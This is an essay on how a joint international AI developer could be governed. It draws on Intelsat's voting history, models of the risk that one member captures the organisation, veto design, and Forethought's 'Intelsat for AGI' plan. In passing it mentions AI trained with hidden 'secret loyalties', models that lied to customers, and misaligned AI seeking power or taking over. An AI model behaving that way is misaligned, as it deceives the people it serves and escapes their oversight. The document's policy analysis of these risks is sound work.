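Europe could easily lose its power to block decisions. If Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States, it needed only another 4% of the votes from European members. After 60 days, decisions on budgets, contracts and launches could pass without any European votes, but if Europe was united in opposition, the United States needed all three of the other countries. Both the Americans and the Europeans therefore had reason to seek the support of Canada, Japan and Australia whenever they disagreed. Nothing could pass without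 the United States.

Enlargement could have weakened the other founders further. New members could hold up to 17% of the votes, while the United States was guaranteed at least 50.5%. At those limits, the other founders would have had only 32.5%. The United States could then have got the extra 12.5% it needed from the new members alone, even if all the other founders objected. A joint AI developer might likewise weaken the checks on its leading member by admitting many small states that depend on that member, even if the leader's share of the votes falls.

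In practice the members took most decisions unanimously. They may have agreed, or some may have seen no point in opposing a majority they could not defeat.

The United States used its influence to choose the type of satellite. AT&T had been working on satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations to follow them across the sky. The United States pushed successfully for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. This choice suited American diplomacy and the American military, which wanted portable stations. It also made the network more affordable for poor countries, so the United States had privileged influence but did not capture the project.

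### Why the United States accepted less

The 1964 agreement required the members to negotiate permanent terms later. This was largely a concession to the Europeans, who expected to be in a stronger position once their technology had improved. The Americans also expected the Europeans to gain strength, but they accepted a later loss of influence because they wanted a quick agreement and cared most about the early decisions. They still tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

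Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. When the renegotiation began that year, the United States already had the prestige and the type of network it wanted. The talks continued until 1971, and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia became the basis for the final text.

The permanent terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat in a transition that ended in 1979. They also added an assembly with one vote for each country and made it easier for members to set up regional networks, which the United States had opposed. With 40% of a weighted vote, the United States could no longer direct Intelsat alone, because it needed more than 10% from other members to win a simple majority.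 It could still block any decision that required more than 60%.

Forethought points out that this exchange would be harder to arrange for AI if the United States expected its dominance to grow. The other members would also take a greater risk by granting it an early majority. Intelsat's most important early decision was the choice of orbit, whereas an early majority in an AI monopoly might determine whose instructions the AI follows. A cap on votes nine years later could come too late to undo that.

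### How the satellite monopoly ended

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. American control of rockets helped protect it. From 1965 a presidential directive prohibited US launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites, and Europe had no rocket of its own that could launch large communications satellites until Ariane in 1979. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

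The protection gradually disappeared. An American rocket carried Symphonie, a French and German satellite, into orbit in 1974. Europe's regional organisation, Eutelsat, launched its first satellite in 1983, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988, and Intelsat lost much of its telephone business to cables in the 1990s.

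Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination meant that poor countries paid the lower prices too, although Intelsat could have charged them much more because they had few alternatives. The United States had once been glad to serve those countries, but it had less reason to court them after the Cold War. Rich members stopped supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

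The United States, the monopoly's main protector, was thus also one of the governments that ended it. An AI monopoly that relied on one member's control of advanced chips could likewise lose its protection if that member changed its policy. It could also lose it if other countries learned to make equally good chips, as Europe learned to launch its own communications satellites.

### Military value, danger and the missing rival

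Satellites mattered to armed forces, but governments could keep military and commercial systems apart. The American military built its own classified satellites, and export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain the technology behind them. The United States could therefore lose its majority at Intelsat without losing much military power. Governments would find it much harder to separate military from commercial AI, because the same general-purpose model could help a company write software and an army plan an attack. Emery‑Xu and colleagues say nuclear weapons transformed warfare but few parts of the economy, and they expect advanced AI to have deep and broad effects. A leading member of an AI monopoly would be sharing commercial profits, as at Intelsat, and giving up sole control of a source of military power, as in the atomic plan.

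Intelsat could operate for years alongside Intersputnik and the regional systems because a rival satellite network could take its customers but didn't endanger anyone. A single rival AI project might cause the disaster that the monopoly was supposed to prevent, so the monopoly's members would need something closer to the Atomic Development Authority's complete control. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but ordinary businesses use them in large numbers, and anyone who obtains software and model weights can copy them. An unauthorised uranium mine would have been a clear violation, whereas a large data centre would be one only if the treaty also restricted lawful commercial computing.

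The Soviet Union was not among Intelsat's founders, and the United States did not much want to include it because the network was partly meant to defeat Soviet influence, whereas the atomic plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that American allies will accept an American majority for a while, at least in a commercial organisation that promises to renegotiate. Those allies might bargain harder over AI, because the United States now depends on the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC for essential parts of the chip supply chain. China would face a decision more like the Soviet Union's in 1946, because it would have to give up its own AI programme. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

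## Whether a captured AI monopoly is worse than none

Countries dissatisfied with Intelsat could eventually switch to other satellites or to cables. The members of a joint AI monopoly would have no such option, because the organisation is meant to prevent alternatives. That suits them while they govern it together, but if one member captured the organisation, the ban on rivals would protect that member from competition.

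An opponent of the plan can therefore argue that a monopoly open to capture is worse than none. This argument depends on four claims: that a monopoly removes the rivals that could hold a captured organisation in check, that control of the most advanced AI could become control over everyone else, that capture is likely enough to matter, and that a world without a monopoly, though dangerous, is less bad than a world under a captured one.

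### How much risk of capture is worth taking

The founders would have to decide without knowing whether anyone would capture the organisation. Let S be the value of a monopoly whose members really share control, K the value of a captured one, N the value of having no monopoly, and p the probability of capture. A monopoly is worth (1 − p)S + pK on average, so the founders should prefer it if

(1 − p)S + pK > N, which means p < (S − N)/(S − K).

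Nobody can measure these values, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that S is 100 and K is 0. If the world without a monopoly is worth 60, the founders should accept a risk of capture of up to 0.4. If it is worth only 20, they should accept up to 0.8. Two people who both put the risk at 0.6 would therefore disagree about whether to found the monopoly if one valued the world without it at 60 and the other at 20.

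The value of K also matters. Let 0 stand for a disaster in which people permanently lose control of AI. Someone might rate a captured monopoly above 0 because advanced AI could make goods so cheap that even a selfish ruler would let most people live comfortably, or below 0 because a lasting tyranny could be worse than extinction.

| Value of no monopoly | K = −50 | K = 0 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
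| N = 60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| N = 20 | 0.53 | 0.80 | No limit |

The last cell has no limit because K is higher than N. Whenever K is at least N, capture is no worse than having no monopoly, so fear of capture gives the founders no reason to hold back.

A shared monopoly could also lose control of its AI. If the chance of that were 20%, S would be 80 instead of 100. With K at 0, the limits would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 and from 0.8 to 0.75. Each privilege that the founders grant to attract a leading member may also raise the risk of capture. In practice, then, they would be accepting a higher p in return for a better chance of participation, which the earlier model of minimum and maximum influence left out by treating capture as a fixed threshold.

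### What rivals can prevent

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether the United States should merge its AGI projects or close all but the leading one. Much of it concerns how rivals restrain a leading developer. Rival companies employ people who understand the technology and have a reason to expose a competitor's misconduct. They also sell advanced AI, so governments, businesses and citizens get tools not far behind the developers' own. A sole developer would have much less reason to release its best systems. It could also train them to have "secret loyalties", or hidden biases towards its developers or some other small group, and fewer outside experts could notice.

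A charter could require the monopoly to accept outside audits and sell its models. Forethought thinks such rules would be weaker than competition, because a company has to compete to survive, while a sole developer could reverse its own policy. But competition can make secret loyalties harder to catch, since an executive in a close race has a ready excuse for skipping checks.

Whoever captured a global monopoly would have even less to fear than whoever captured a merger of American projects, which would still have Chinese rivals. The other members would have closed their own programmes. To restart them, they would need chips that the organisation controlled, and they would be competing with a captor that already had the best AI in the world. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that states usually keep agreements because they can expect retaliation later if they cheat. With AI this powerful,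 one successful violation might leave nobody able to retaliate.

Rivals can restrain a leader only if they stay close behind. Forethought suggests forcing the leader to sell cheap access to models near the frontier, and to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Without such rules, one company might pull far ahead by using AI for its research. The rivals could also collude. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that if several people have access to an AGI capable of dominating humanity, any one of them could try to use it that way. Having more rivals therefore increases the number of people who could try to seize power as well as the number who could stop them.

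The members of a joint monopoly would keep their armies, tax revenues and courts. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that the organisation itself might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, much as an international scientific agency would have no missiles to deliver a warhead. This offers some protection against a coup by the laboratory's staff, at least until AI can produce weapons with little human help. But it would not protect against a leading member that captured the organisation, because the leading members already have large armies.

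### How a laboratory could become a government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. He assumes that people can align AGI, meaning they can make it pursue the goals they choose. The project then has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and the most obvious answer is the project's governing board. The board would also control any systems the AI built.

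MacAskill then supposes an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Unless other states acted fast, the board would decide what happened to the world, including whether to give power back.

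This would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the improvement lasted and how little the project needed from outsiders in the meantime. A project that relied on foreign factories for new chips would still have to bargain with their owners. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but he says only that the evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one. He also accepts that bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors catch up. In that case, a captured monopoly would be more like a harmful cartel than a government, and K would be well above 0.

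The type of project matters too. MacAskill considers a private company the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it gave them access to the model weights. A consortium of governments would be harder to pressure this way, because it would have more military power, fewer outside adversaries, and perhaps control of the entire chip supply chain.

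MacAskill still prefers the consortium because its members could oppose any government among them that became authoritarian. He thinks avoiding autocracy matters far more than including every country. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million. Going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten, though the billions left out might not find this comparison persuasive.

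His other suggestions follow from the same fear. He prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because 64% of people surveyed in 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. He wants the first arrangement to expire after a set period so that its members can design a better one with the help of AI. He also wants outsiders to receive a share of the benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. He holds these views weakly, and says only that the prospect of world government makes these features more desirable, not that they are best all things considered.

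Capture would remove the consortium's main advantage, which is that its members check one another, and leave the captor with an organisation that outsiders find unusually hard to stop. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that an AGI that people fail to align may take over, while an aligned one gives its holders more power than any existing technology. Plausibly, no human can be trusted with that much power. If the joint laboratory achieved its founders' main goal and solved the alignment problem, capture would therefore be worse, because the captor would have much more to gain.

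### How likely capture is

Emery‑Xu and colleagues treat capture as one of the main security risks of an international monopoly. The organisation might take power for itself, or a state or group of states might gain political control of it and shut others out of the benefits. They expect countries of the Global South to hesitate before trusting developed nations with such power. Every government would also ask whether a rival could cheat. Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude that, unless a monopoly evolved by itself, states would consider one only if they had an acute common interest in ending the competition.

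The critique shows how capture could happen but gives no probability, and there is no good historical basis for estimating one. American influence over Intelsat and the IMF is a poor guide. Neither organisation controlled anything that would have let one member rule the others, so the temptation to capture it was much weaker than it would be with superintelligence.

The founders also face a risk of capture that accumulates over time. If the chance of capture were 1% a year, it would reach about 18% over 20 years, the period for which *A Narrow Path* aims to hold off superintelligence. At 3% a year it would reach 46%, which is above the limit of 0.4 when N is 60. These figures assume a constant yearly risk, but it might fall as members learned how to watch one another, then rise sharply when the laboratory came close to building something decisive.

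The formula should also use the same definition of capture for p and K. If capture means only the ability to misuse the organisation, p may be high, but some captors will hold back, so K should be the average outcome under good and bad captors. Suppose half would govern as if nothing had happened, which is worth 80, and half would be as bad as losing control of AI. K would be 40, and the limit would rise from 0.4 to 0.67. If capture means actual misuse, p is lower but K is closer to 0. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever builds transformative AI.

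### What would happen without a monopoly

Much of the disagreement about the monopoly is over N, because people imagine very different worlds without one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people lose control of AI, a 30% chance that one state dominates the rest, and a 60% chance that power stays divided and AI goes well. If both disasters are worth 0 and the good outcome is worth 100, N is 60. If the chances are instead 60%, 20% and 20%, N is 20. In this simple version, the monopoly is worth founding if the chance of capture is lower than the combined chance of the two disasters without it.

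In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. In their table, "bad lock-in" means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
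|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they show that people whose main concern is loss of control can also worry about domination.

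**A race between states.** In the national project that Barnett and Scher describe, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development worldwide. To succeed, it would have to keep its lead, avoid war, keep its AI under control and prevent a power grab at home. The race would preserve rivals only until one side won. In another version, each country keeps its rivals from getting too far ahead by threatening to sabotage their projects, which works only while all of them can see what the others are doing. Barnett and Scher think such monitoring is possible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

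Forethought is more hopeful about several companies competing under good rules. It concludes that nobody should be confident about whether merging Western projects would be good or bad. It tentatively guesses that a merger is probably net bad, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree. A sole project would work more closely with the American government and leave fewer independent centres of power, which would make a coup easier.

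Forethought doubts that a merger would bring enough safety to make up for this. American companies would stop racing one another, but regulation might achieve much of that without a merger, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal model weights. Security might improve, with fewer systems to defend and more government help, but a single large project would also be a more tempting target.

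The authors list several ways they could be wrong. Regulation might fail, or China might lack the chips to speed up. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. This estimate matters a great deal, because at 60% there would be far more to gain from a single careful developer. Barnett and Scher think light regulation would be extremely unsafe, but Forethought has stricter rules in mind than those in their scenario.

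The analysis applies only partly to a global monopoly. An agreement that included China could end the race that a Western merger might intensify, but it would also remove the Chinese projects as a check on American power.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The companies would obey the laws of their host country, probably the United States, which could block unsafe products or halt development. The host would promise not to seize the companies, and wealthy and powerful investors at home and abroad would have a reason to hold it to that promise. Rival states could also invest, perhaps up to 20% per country, and have some say through their shareholder votes. Bostrom presents this as a stopgap until superintelligence arrives, and considers it close enough to existing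 practice to set up quickly.

Bostrom points out that an American government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. He estimates the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, at 0.96 for such a project and roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Both distributions are very unequal, and the figures measure ownership better than control. For example, his illustrative company has shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If 1% of its shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one each, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes.

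The model also allows either one company or several, and Bostrom takes no position on which is better. A single company that governments shielded from competition would be a monopoly too, so most of the worries about capture would apply to it. Several companies would still have rivals, but they would also still be under pressure to race. Bostrom doubts that the chance to invest would currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

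His objections to a joint international project are more practical. It would need a great deal of public money, it might be slow, and having staff from many countries would make secrets hard to protect. But he concedes that governments might be more willing to close their own programmes for an international body than for an American company.

**Dominance by one state.** Emery‑Xu and colleagues identify four ways to govern military AI that they think might work. The powers that already have advanced AI could keep it to themselves and agree on how to use it, states could accept verified limits on development, or states could create an international monopoly. In the fourth, one actor would come to dominate through economies of scale, a growing technical lead or a temporary advantage that it made permanent. They consider this outcome "perhaps not unlikely" and the most ethically troubling, although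 it might calm the race once the others saw they could not catch up.

If one state would probably dominate anyway, the argument against a joint monopoly is much weaker. Suppose the United States would either capture the monopoly or dominate without it, with similar results. K would then equal N, the limit on p would be 1, and even a small chance of truly shared control would justify the attempt. The two outcomes might differ somewhat, though. A captured organisation might still have foreign staff who could warn their governments, but it might also have persuaded those governments to close the programmes they could have used to resist.

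Each government would also make this calculation for itself. An American official who expected the United States to capture the monopoly might put K at 70 and N at 60, and so accept any risk of capture. A Chinese official who put K at 0 for the same capture would accept a risk of no more than 0.4. The two could therefore disagree about whether to sign even if they agreed on every probability.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues find a club of leading powers, similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most feasible arrangement. The powers that have advanced AI would keep it from spreading, agree on norms for its use and compensate everyone else. There would be no joint laboratory to capture, and no leading state would have to give up its programme. But the club would be enough only if its members no longer thought more powerful AI was worth taking risks for. Otherwise, they would keep racing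 one another. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether a club, verified limits or a monopoly is the most workable.

### If losing control is the greater danger

In an online discussion of Forethought's analysis, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one contributor compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned AIs. The contributor argues that a misaligned AI does more harm than an aligned one does good, because destroying or extorting people is easier than protecting them. They conclude that humanity should build AGIs as seldom as possible, and do alignment research in between to improve the odds that the next one is aligned.

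If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a disastrous AI, the total risk is 5% with one project, 9.75% with two and about 26% with six. The contributor makes a similar calculation about theft. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing from one central project but a 33% chance of stealing from each of three, their chance of succeeding at least once is 70% with three projects. A defender of Forethought answered that security only has to be good enough, and that the American government could probably protect between two and five projects.

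Assuming that the projects' risks are independent may overstate the danger of having several. If they all use the same flawed method, six are not much riskier than one. A sole developer could also take many risks by training one system after another. Forethought's defender added that one responsible company could improve everyone's chances by sharing a solution to alignment, or by showing that ordinary training methods produce AI that seeks power. The first contributor doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and later noted that customers kept using capable models that plainly lied to them. The defender eventually thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

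Contributors to the same discussion found the case for merging American and Chinese projects stronger than the case for a merger within the United States, because the US government can regulate competition between American companies but nobody can regulate competition between the two governments. Some still worried that countries with different ideologies would try to seize a global project, and others thought that China and the United States were very unlikely to agree to one.

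People who fear loss of control often stress that it would be permanent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that developers may therefore be unable to learn by trial and error, and that a central project should measure how hard alignment is and stop if it is not on track. This is a good reason for caution, but a dictatorship supported by superintelligence might also be permanent, so permanence alone doesn't settle which danger should count for more.

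*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls AI development "a race to suicide". On this view, nobody is close to being able to control superintelligence, so an unrestrained race is worth almost nothing. If N is 5 and K is 0, the formula would permit a capture risk of up to 0.95. But on the same view, a joint laboratory that built superintelligence with existing methods would also kill everyone, even if its members voted fairly. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty banning superintelligence, enforced by military action if necessary. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also calls for a ban, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

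Capture could also increase the danger of losing control of AI. A captor could overrule other members who insisted on another year of tests. One contributor to the discussion abandoned the idea of a centralised American project because they expected the Trump administration to hand it to somebody who ignored the risks. A captor that took the dangers seriously might be as careful as the full membership, but the founders could not choose what kind of captor they got.

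A halt, which Barnett and Scher prefer, would avoid much of this. An agreement strong enough to create a monopoly would already include inspections and chip controls, and governments could use these to stop frontier development everywhere without opening a joint laboratory. There would then be no superintelligence project to seize. If such a halt were worth 80, the founders of a monopoly should accept a capture risk of at most 0.2.

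A halt would still need a body to run inspections and control chips, and a state could try to capture that body too, which may be one reason to rate the danger of bad lock-in as medium. The halt might also be temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites a proposal by Scher and others that makes creating a cautious, globally monitored AI project one of the conditions for ending a halt. Governments that took this route would eventually have to negotiate over control of a joint developer, but by then they might know more about whether anyone could build superintelligence safely.

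## Which powers a leading member could hold without defeating the purpose

Governments that founded a joint AI developer could let its leading member decide some questions alone, give it a veto over others and allow it no special say over the rest. A government could do little harm with the final word on where a data centre gets its electricity, but the final word on whose instructions the AI follows would give it control of the organisation. A privilege is tolerable if the organisation can still end dangerous AI development elsewhere, prevent any one state from having sole control, and share the benefits.

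### Blocking and directing

The sociologist James Coleman devised separate measures for a voter's ability to block decisions and to get them passed. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, calls them "the power to prevent action" and "the power to initiate action". Both measures consider every possible combination of members voting yes. A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning combinations that would fail without that member. Its power to initiate action is the share of losing combinations that would win if it joined.

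In the UN Security Council, the United States has far more power to prevent action than to initiate it. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. If abstentions count as votes against, only 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations pass. The United States belongs to all 848, so its power to prevent is 100%. But it could turn only 848 of the 31,920 losing combinations into winning ones by joining them, so its power to initiate is 2.7%. These percentages assume that every combination is equally likely, although governments tend to vote with their allies. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the Council's original structure nearly immobilised it.

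A leading AI state's veto would therefore threaten shared control much less than a majority would. It could still damage the other two purposes by stopping the organisation from enforcing a ban or distributing medicines.

A veto can also turn into directing power, depending on what happens when the members disagree. Suppose a training run continues until the board votes to stop it. A member with a veto over that vote can keep the run going against everyone else's wishes. If the run instead needs the board's approval every month, the same member's veto can only end it. The founders could make vetoes safer by requiring repeated approval for anything dangerous.

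*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a long halt to frontier AI, gives the American and Chinese governments one veto that can slow development and another that can let it continue. The treaty bans most training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either government can refuse, so the more cautious one sets the limit. The head of the treaty's technical body can also tighten the general limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. That change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it, so here the less cautious government sets the limit.

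### A veto over one's own punishment

A leading member that vetoes a new AI system also goes without it, provided the member obeys the ban on outside development. But a veto over its own punishment would let it keep whatever it gained by cheating while the other members go on obeying the rules.

Suppose a leading member could gain 20 from a secret training run and has a 50% chance of being caught. If the penalty is 60, its expected loss is 30, so it is better off obeying. If it can veto the penalty and would lose only 10 from embarrassment, its expected loss falls to 5, and it is much better off cheating. The veto removes most of the member's reason to obey, even if the member never uses it.

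The draft treaty for a halt requires the American and Chinese governments to both agree before inspectors can make a surprise inspection, so each could apparently block one at its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused country cannot block such an inspection alone. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting each country watch the other with its own satellites and intelligence services, and by protecting whistleblowers.

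The obvious remedy is to bar the accused member from voting. A leading member could reasonably object that the others might accuse it falsely to extract its technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar danger, that a supermajority of states could write rules that throttle one country's chips or force the leading developer to share its technology. Technical inspectors could reduce the risk of false accusations by first establishing whether a violation had occurred. The other members would then vote only on which penalty to impose, from a list in the founding treaty.

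### Extortion and frozen advantages

Even a veto over new training runs can do harm. Suppose a run would be worth 30 to the leading member and 70 to the others. The leader could threaten to veto it unless the others handed over half of their gain. The leader would lose 30 by carrying out the threat, so the others might refuse. But if the leader had secretly built an equivalent system at home, it would lose nothing by vetoing the run, and the threat would be easy to believe. It might even prefer to veto every run to keep its lead.

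*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a similar problem for AI chips with a tamper-resistant component that enforces internationally agreed rules. Every state in a small group of "approvers" would have to sign each update to the rules with a cryptographic key. An update might last three months, after which the chips would lock unless the approvers had signed another. Requiring every signature would protect each approver from rules aimed at it, but any one of them could also threaten to halt the world's AI industry by refusing to sign.

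One proposed remedy is to let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. One state could then stop a change but could not shut everything down. But if there are only three approvers, two of them could refuse to extend the rules until the third gave in. And if an extension needs too few signatures, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres.

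A state that had learned to evade the old rules would also benefit from extending them. It could veto every repair and remain the only country free of the restrictions. Letting a majority keep the existing rules in force therefore prevents extortion, but it doesn't stop a state from using its veto to protect this advantage. To stop that, the other members need inspections and a way to repair a rule without the consent of the state evading it.

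The same analysis discusses accepting the hostage problem on purpose. AI research could affect everyone's survival, so it may be reasonable to require every major power's agreement for research to continue. This veto would do less damage if the rules separated research chips from those that run existing systems. A dispute could then halt new research while hospitals and businesses kept the AI they already used. That separation would be difficult to build into early versions of the chips.

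### Routine, major and irreversible decisions

A joint laboratory would make thousands of small decisions, and its members could not negotiate over all of them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough review of the literature, describes how requiring more agreement slows decisions but gives a majority fewer chances to exploit the minority. Organisations usually keep their strictest voting rules for money, security and changes to their founding treaties.

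The IMF requires 70% of votes for investment decisions and 85% for amendments and changes to quotas, which largely determine voting shares. The United States is the only member with more than 15% of the votes, so it can block amendments and quota changes by itself. ITER, a fusion energy project whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union (EU), gives the EU about 45% of the votes and every other member far less. But its members must agree unanimously on the budget, new members and the director-general, so the EU can't appoint the head of the project by itself.

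*Voting Rules in International Organizations* argues that all the usual voting systems are unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design one that is both efficient and fair. It suggests quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on a question costs more than the last. One vote might cost 1 unit, two votes 4 and ten votes 100. A leading AI state could then win on the few questions it cared about most, which would formalise the temporary overrides that Stone describes. But it might care most about whose orders the AI follows, and winning on that question could defeat the purpose of the monopoly.

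It therefore also matters whether members can undo a decision. For example, they can replace a bad supplier the following year but cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. The table applies these distinctions to nine powers. Its answers are judgements that assume inspectors could find a secret training run.

| Power | Could the leading member safely block it alone? | Could it safely order it alone? |
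|---|---|---|
| Starting a frontier training run | Yes | No |
| Stopping a run | No | Yes, for a short time |
| Releasing a system | Yes, for a limited time | No |
| Writing the model specification | Yes | No |
| Copying or moving the weights | Yes | No |
| Choosing contractors | Yes | No, if they handle the weights |
| Naming the director | Yes | Yes, if the others can dismiss the director |
| Hosting data centres | Yes, on its own territory | Yes, for a limited share |
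| Punishing violations | No | No |

Pausing a training run costs money and delays the work, but members can usually restart it later. The leading member and several others could each safely have the power to order an emergency stop of thirty days, the same length as the emergency limits in the draft treaty. The rules would have to prevent the leading member from ordering one stop after another. Starting a run is more serious because the resulting system might escape control, and nobody can be sure beforehand what it will be able to do.

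**Release.** The organisation can let customers use a system on its own computers and withdraw access if something goes wrong, but it cannot withdraw weights once it has published them. A leading member that vetoed either kind of release for a long time could deprive the other members of the benefits, particularly if it used the system itself in the meantime. It would have less reason to delay if the rules barred every member from using a system until all of them could.

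A leading member's veto over changes to the model specification is tolerable if the members drew up the first version together, because blocking a change leaves the existing specification in place. If there is no specification yet, a veto delays the first system, which is also tolerable unless the leading member has a system of its own. Sole power to write the specification would amount to capture, however limited the leading member's other privileges were.

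Hosting data centres brings jobs, tax revenue and first-hand technical experience, and a leading member could have more of these than other members without controlling the AI. But if all the computers and a complete copy of the weights are on one country's territory, its government can seize them. A leading member could safely host about half of the computing power only if the rest could keep running on its own and no government held a complete copy of the weights.

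**Contractors.** Intelsat gave members contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies matched others on price and quality. An AI monopoly could offer a similar privilege for buildings, cooling equipment or electricity. The privilege would be riskier for the company that trains the AI, because its engineers could copy the weights or give the system a hidden loyalty. The leading member might have little need to choose that company, since all the credible candidates could be owned by its citizens. The other members would be safer if they could send staff to work inside the company and have a second company check its work.

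The leading member could nominate the director if the other members could dismiss the director without the leading member's consent. If the leading member controlled both appointment and dismissal, the director would have good reason to share more information with it than with anyone else.

### How votes would work in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's plan, which William MacAskill calls "Intelsat for AGI", is the most detailed attempt to divide powers in this way. Its core idea, set out in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that other countries can get most of the benefits of an international project by having real influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

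The plan bases votes on ownership shares. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Half of that 10% is divided equally among those countries and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies and individuals cannot vote.

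If some 190 countries qualified for the 10%, India, with nearly 18% of the world's population, would receive only about 0.9% of the votes, about half the average founder's share. It would also have to buy shares to get a seat on the board, which is open only to countries that have provided more than 1% of the investment.

The United States can make routine decisions alone with its 52%. Major ones need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. If every share carries a vote, the results are as follows:

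- The United States can block any major decision.
- The United States and the other eight founders have 67%, which is a third of a percentage point more than they need.
- All the other countries together have 33%, a third of a point too little to block a decision that the founders support.
- Any four founders can block a major decision, even if they have only about 7.5% of the votes between them.

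The last of these gives real power to the four founders that MacAskill chose for their part in the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States could not change the AI's basic aims with only Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand on its side.

The draft treaty at the end of the plan leaves out the founders' condition and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. MacAskill describes the document as work in progress, so the omission may be an oversight, but it removes the most important limit on American power.

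The draft also leaves unclear which shares would count towards the total. Unsold and company-held shares carry no votes. The 10% for non-members in good standing may not carry votes either, since the draft promises influence to members but only profits, access and assurances about sovereignty to non-members. The following table is calculated from the published terms, on the assumption that the organisation excludes non-voting shares from the total.

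| Shares that carry votes | Total | American share of the vote | Further points needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23 for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases, the draft treaty would let the United States write the model specification, release the weights and amend the treaty without any other country's vote.

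Coleman's measures of voting power show how much the missing founders' condition matters. Suppose the 23% carries no votes. With the condition, 93 of the 512 possible combinations of founders (18%) could pass a major decision. The American power to prevent a decision is 100% and its power to initiate one is 22%. For each of the other founders, the power to prevent is 38% and the power to initiate is 8%. Without the condition, the American power to initiate rises to 100%, and no other country has any power to prevent or initiate a decision.

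Sales to other countries would gradually improve this by diluting the United States' share of the vote. If the 10% carries votes, the United States falls below two thirds once other countries have bought, and can vote, more than one of the 23 points. To reach two thirds again, it would at first need only a fraction of a point from another voter, then about two thirds of a point more for each further point sold. The timing of these sales isn't listed as a major decision, so the United States might be able to delay them.

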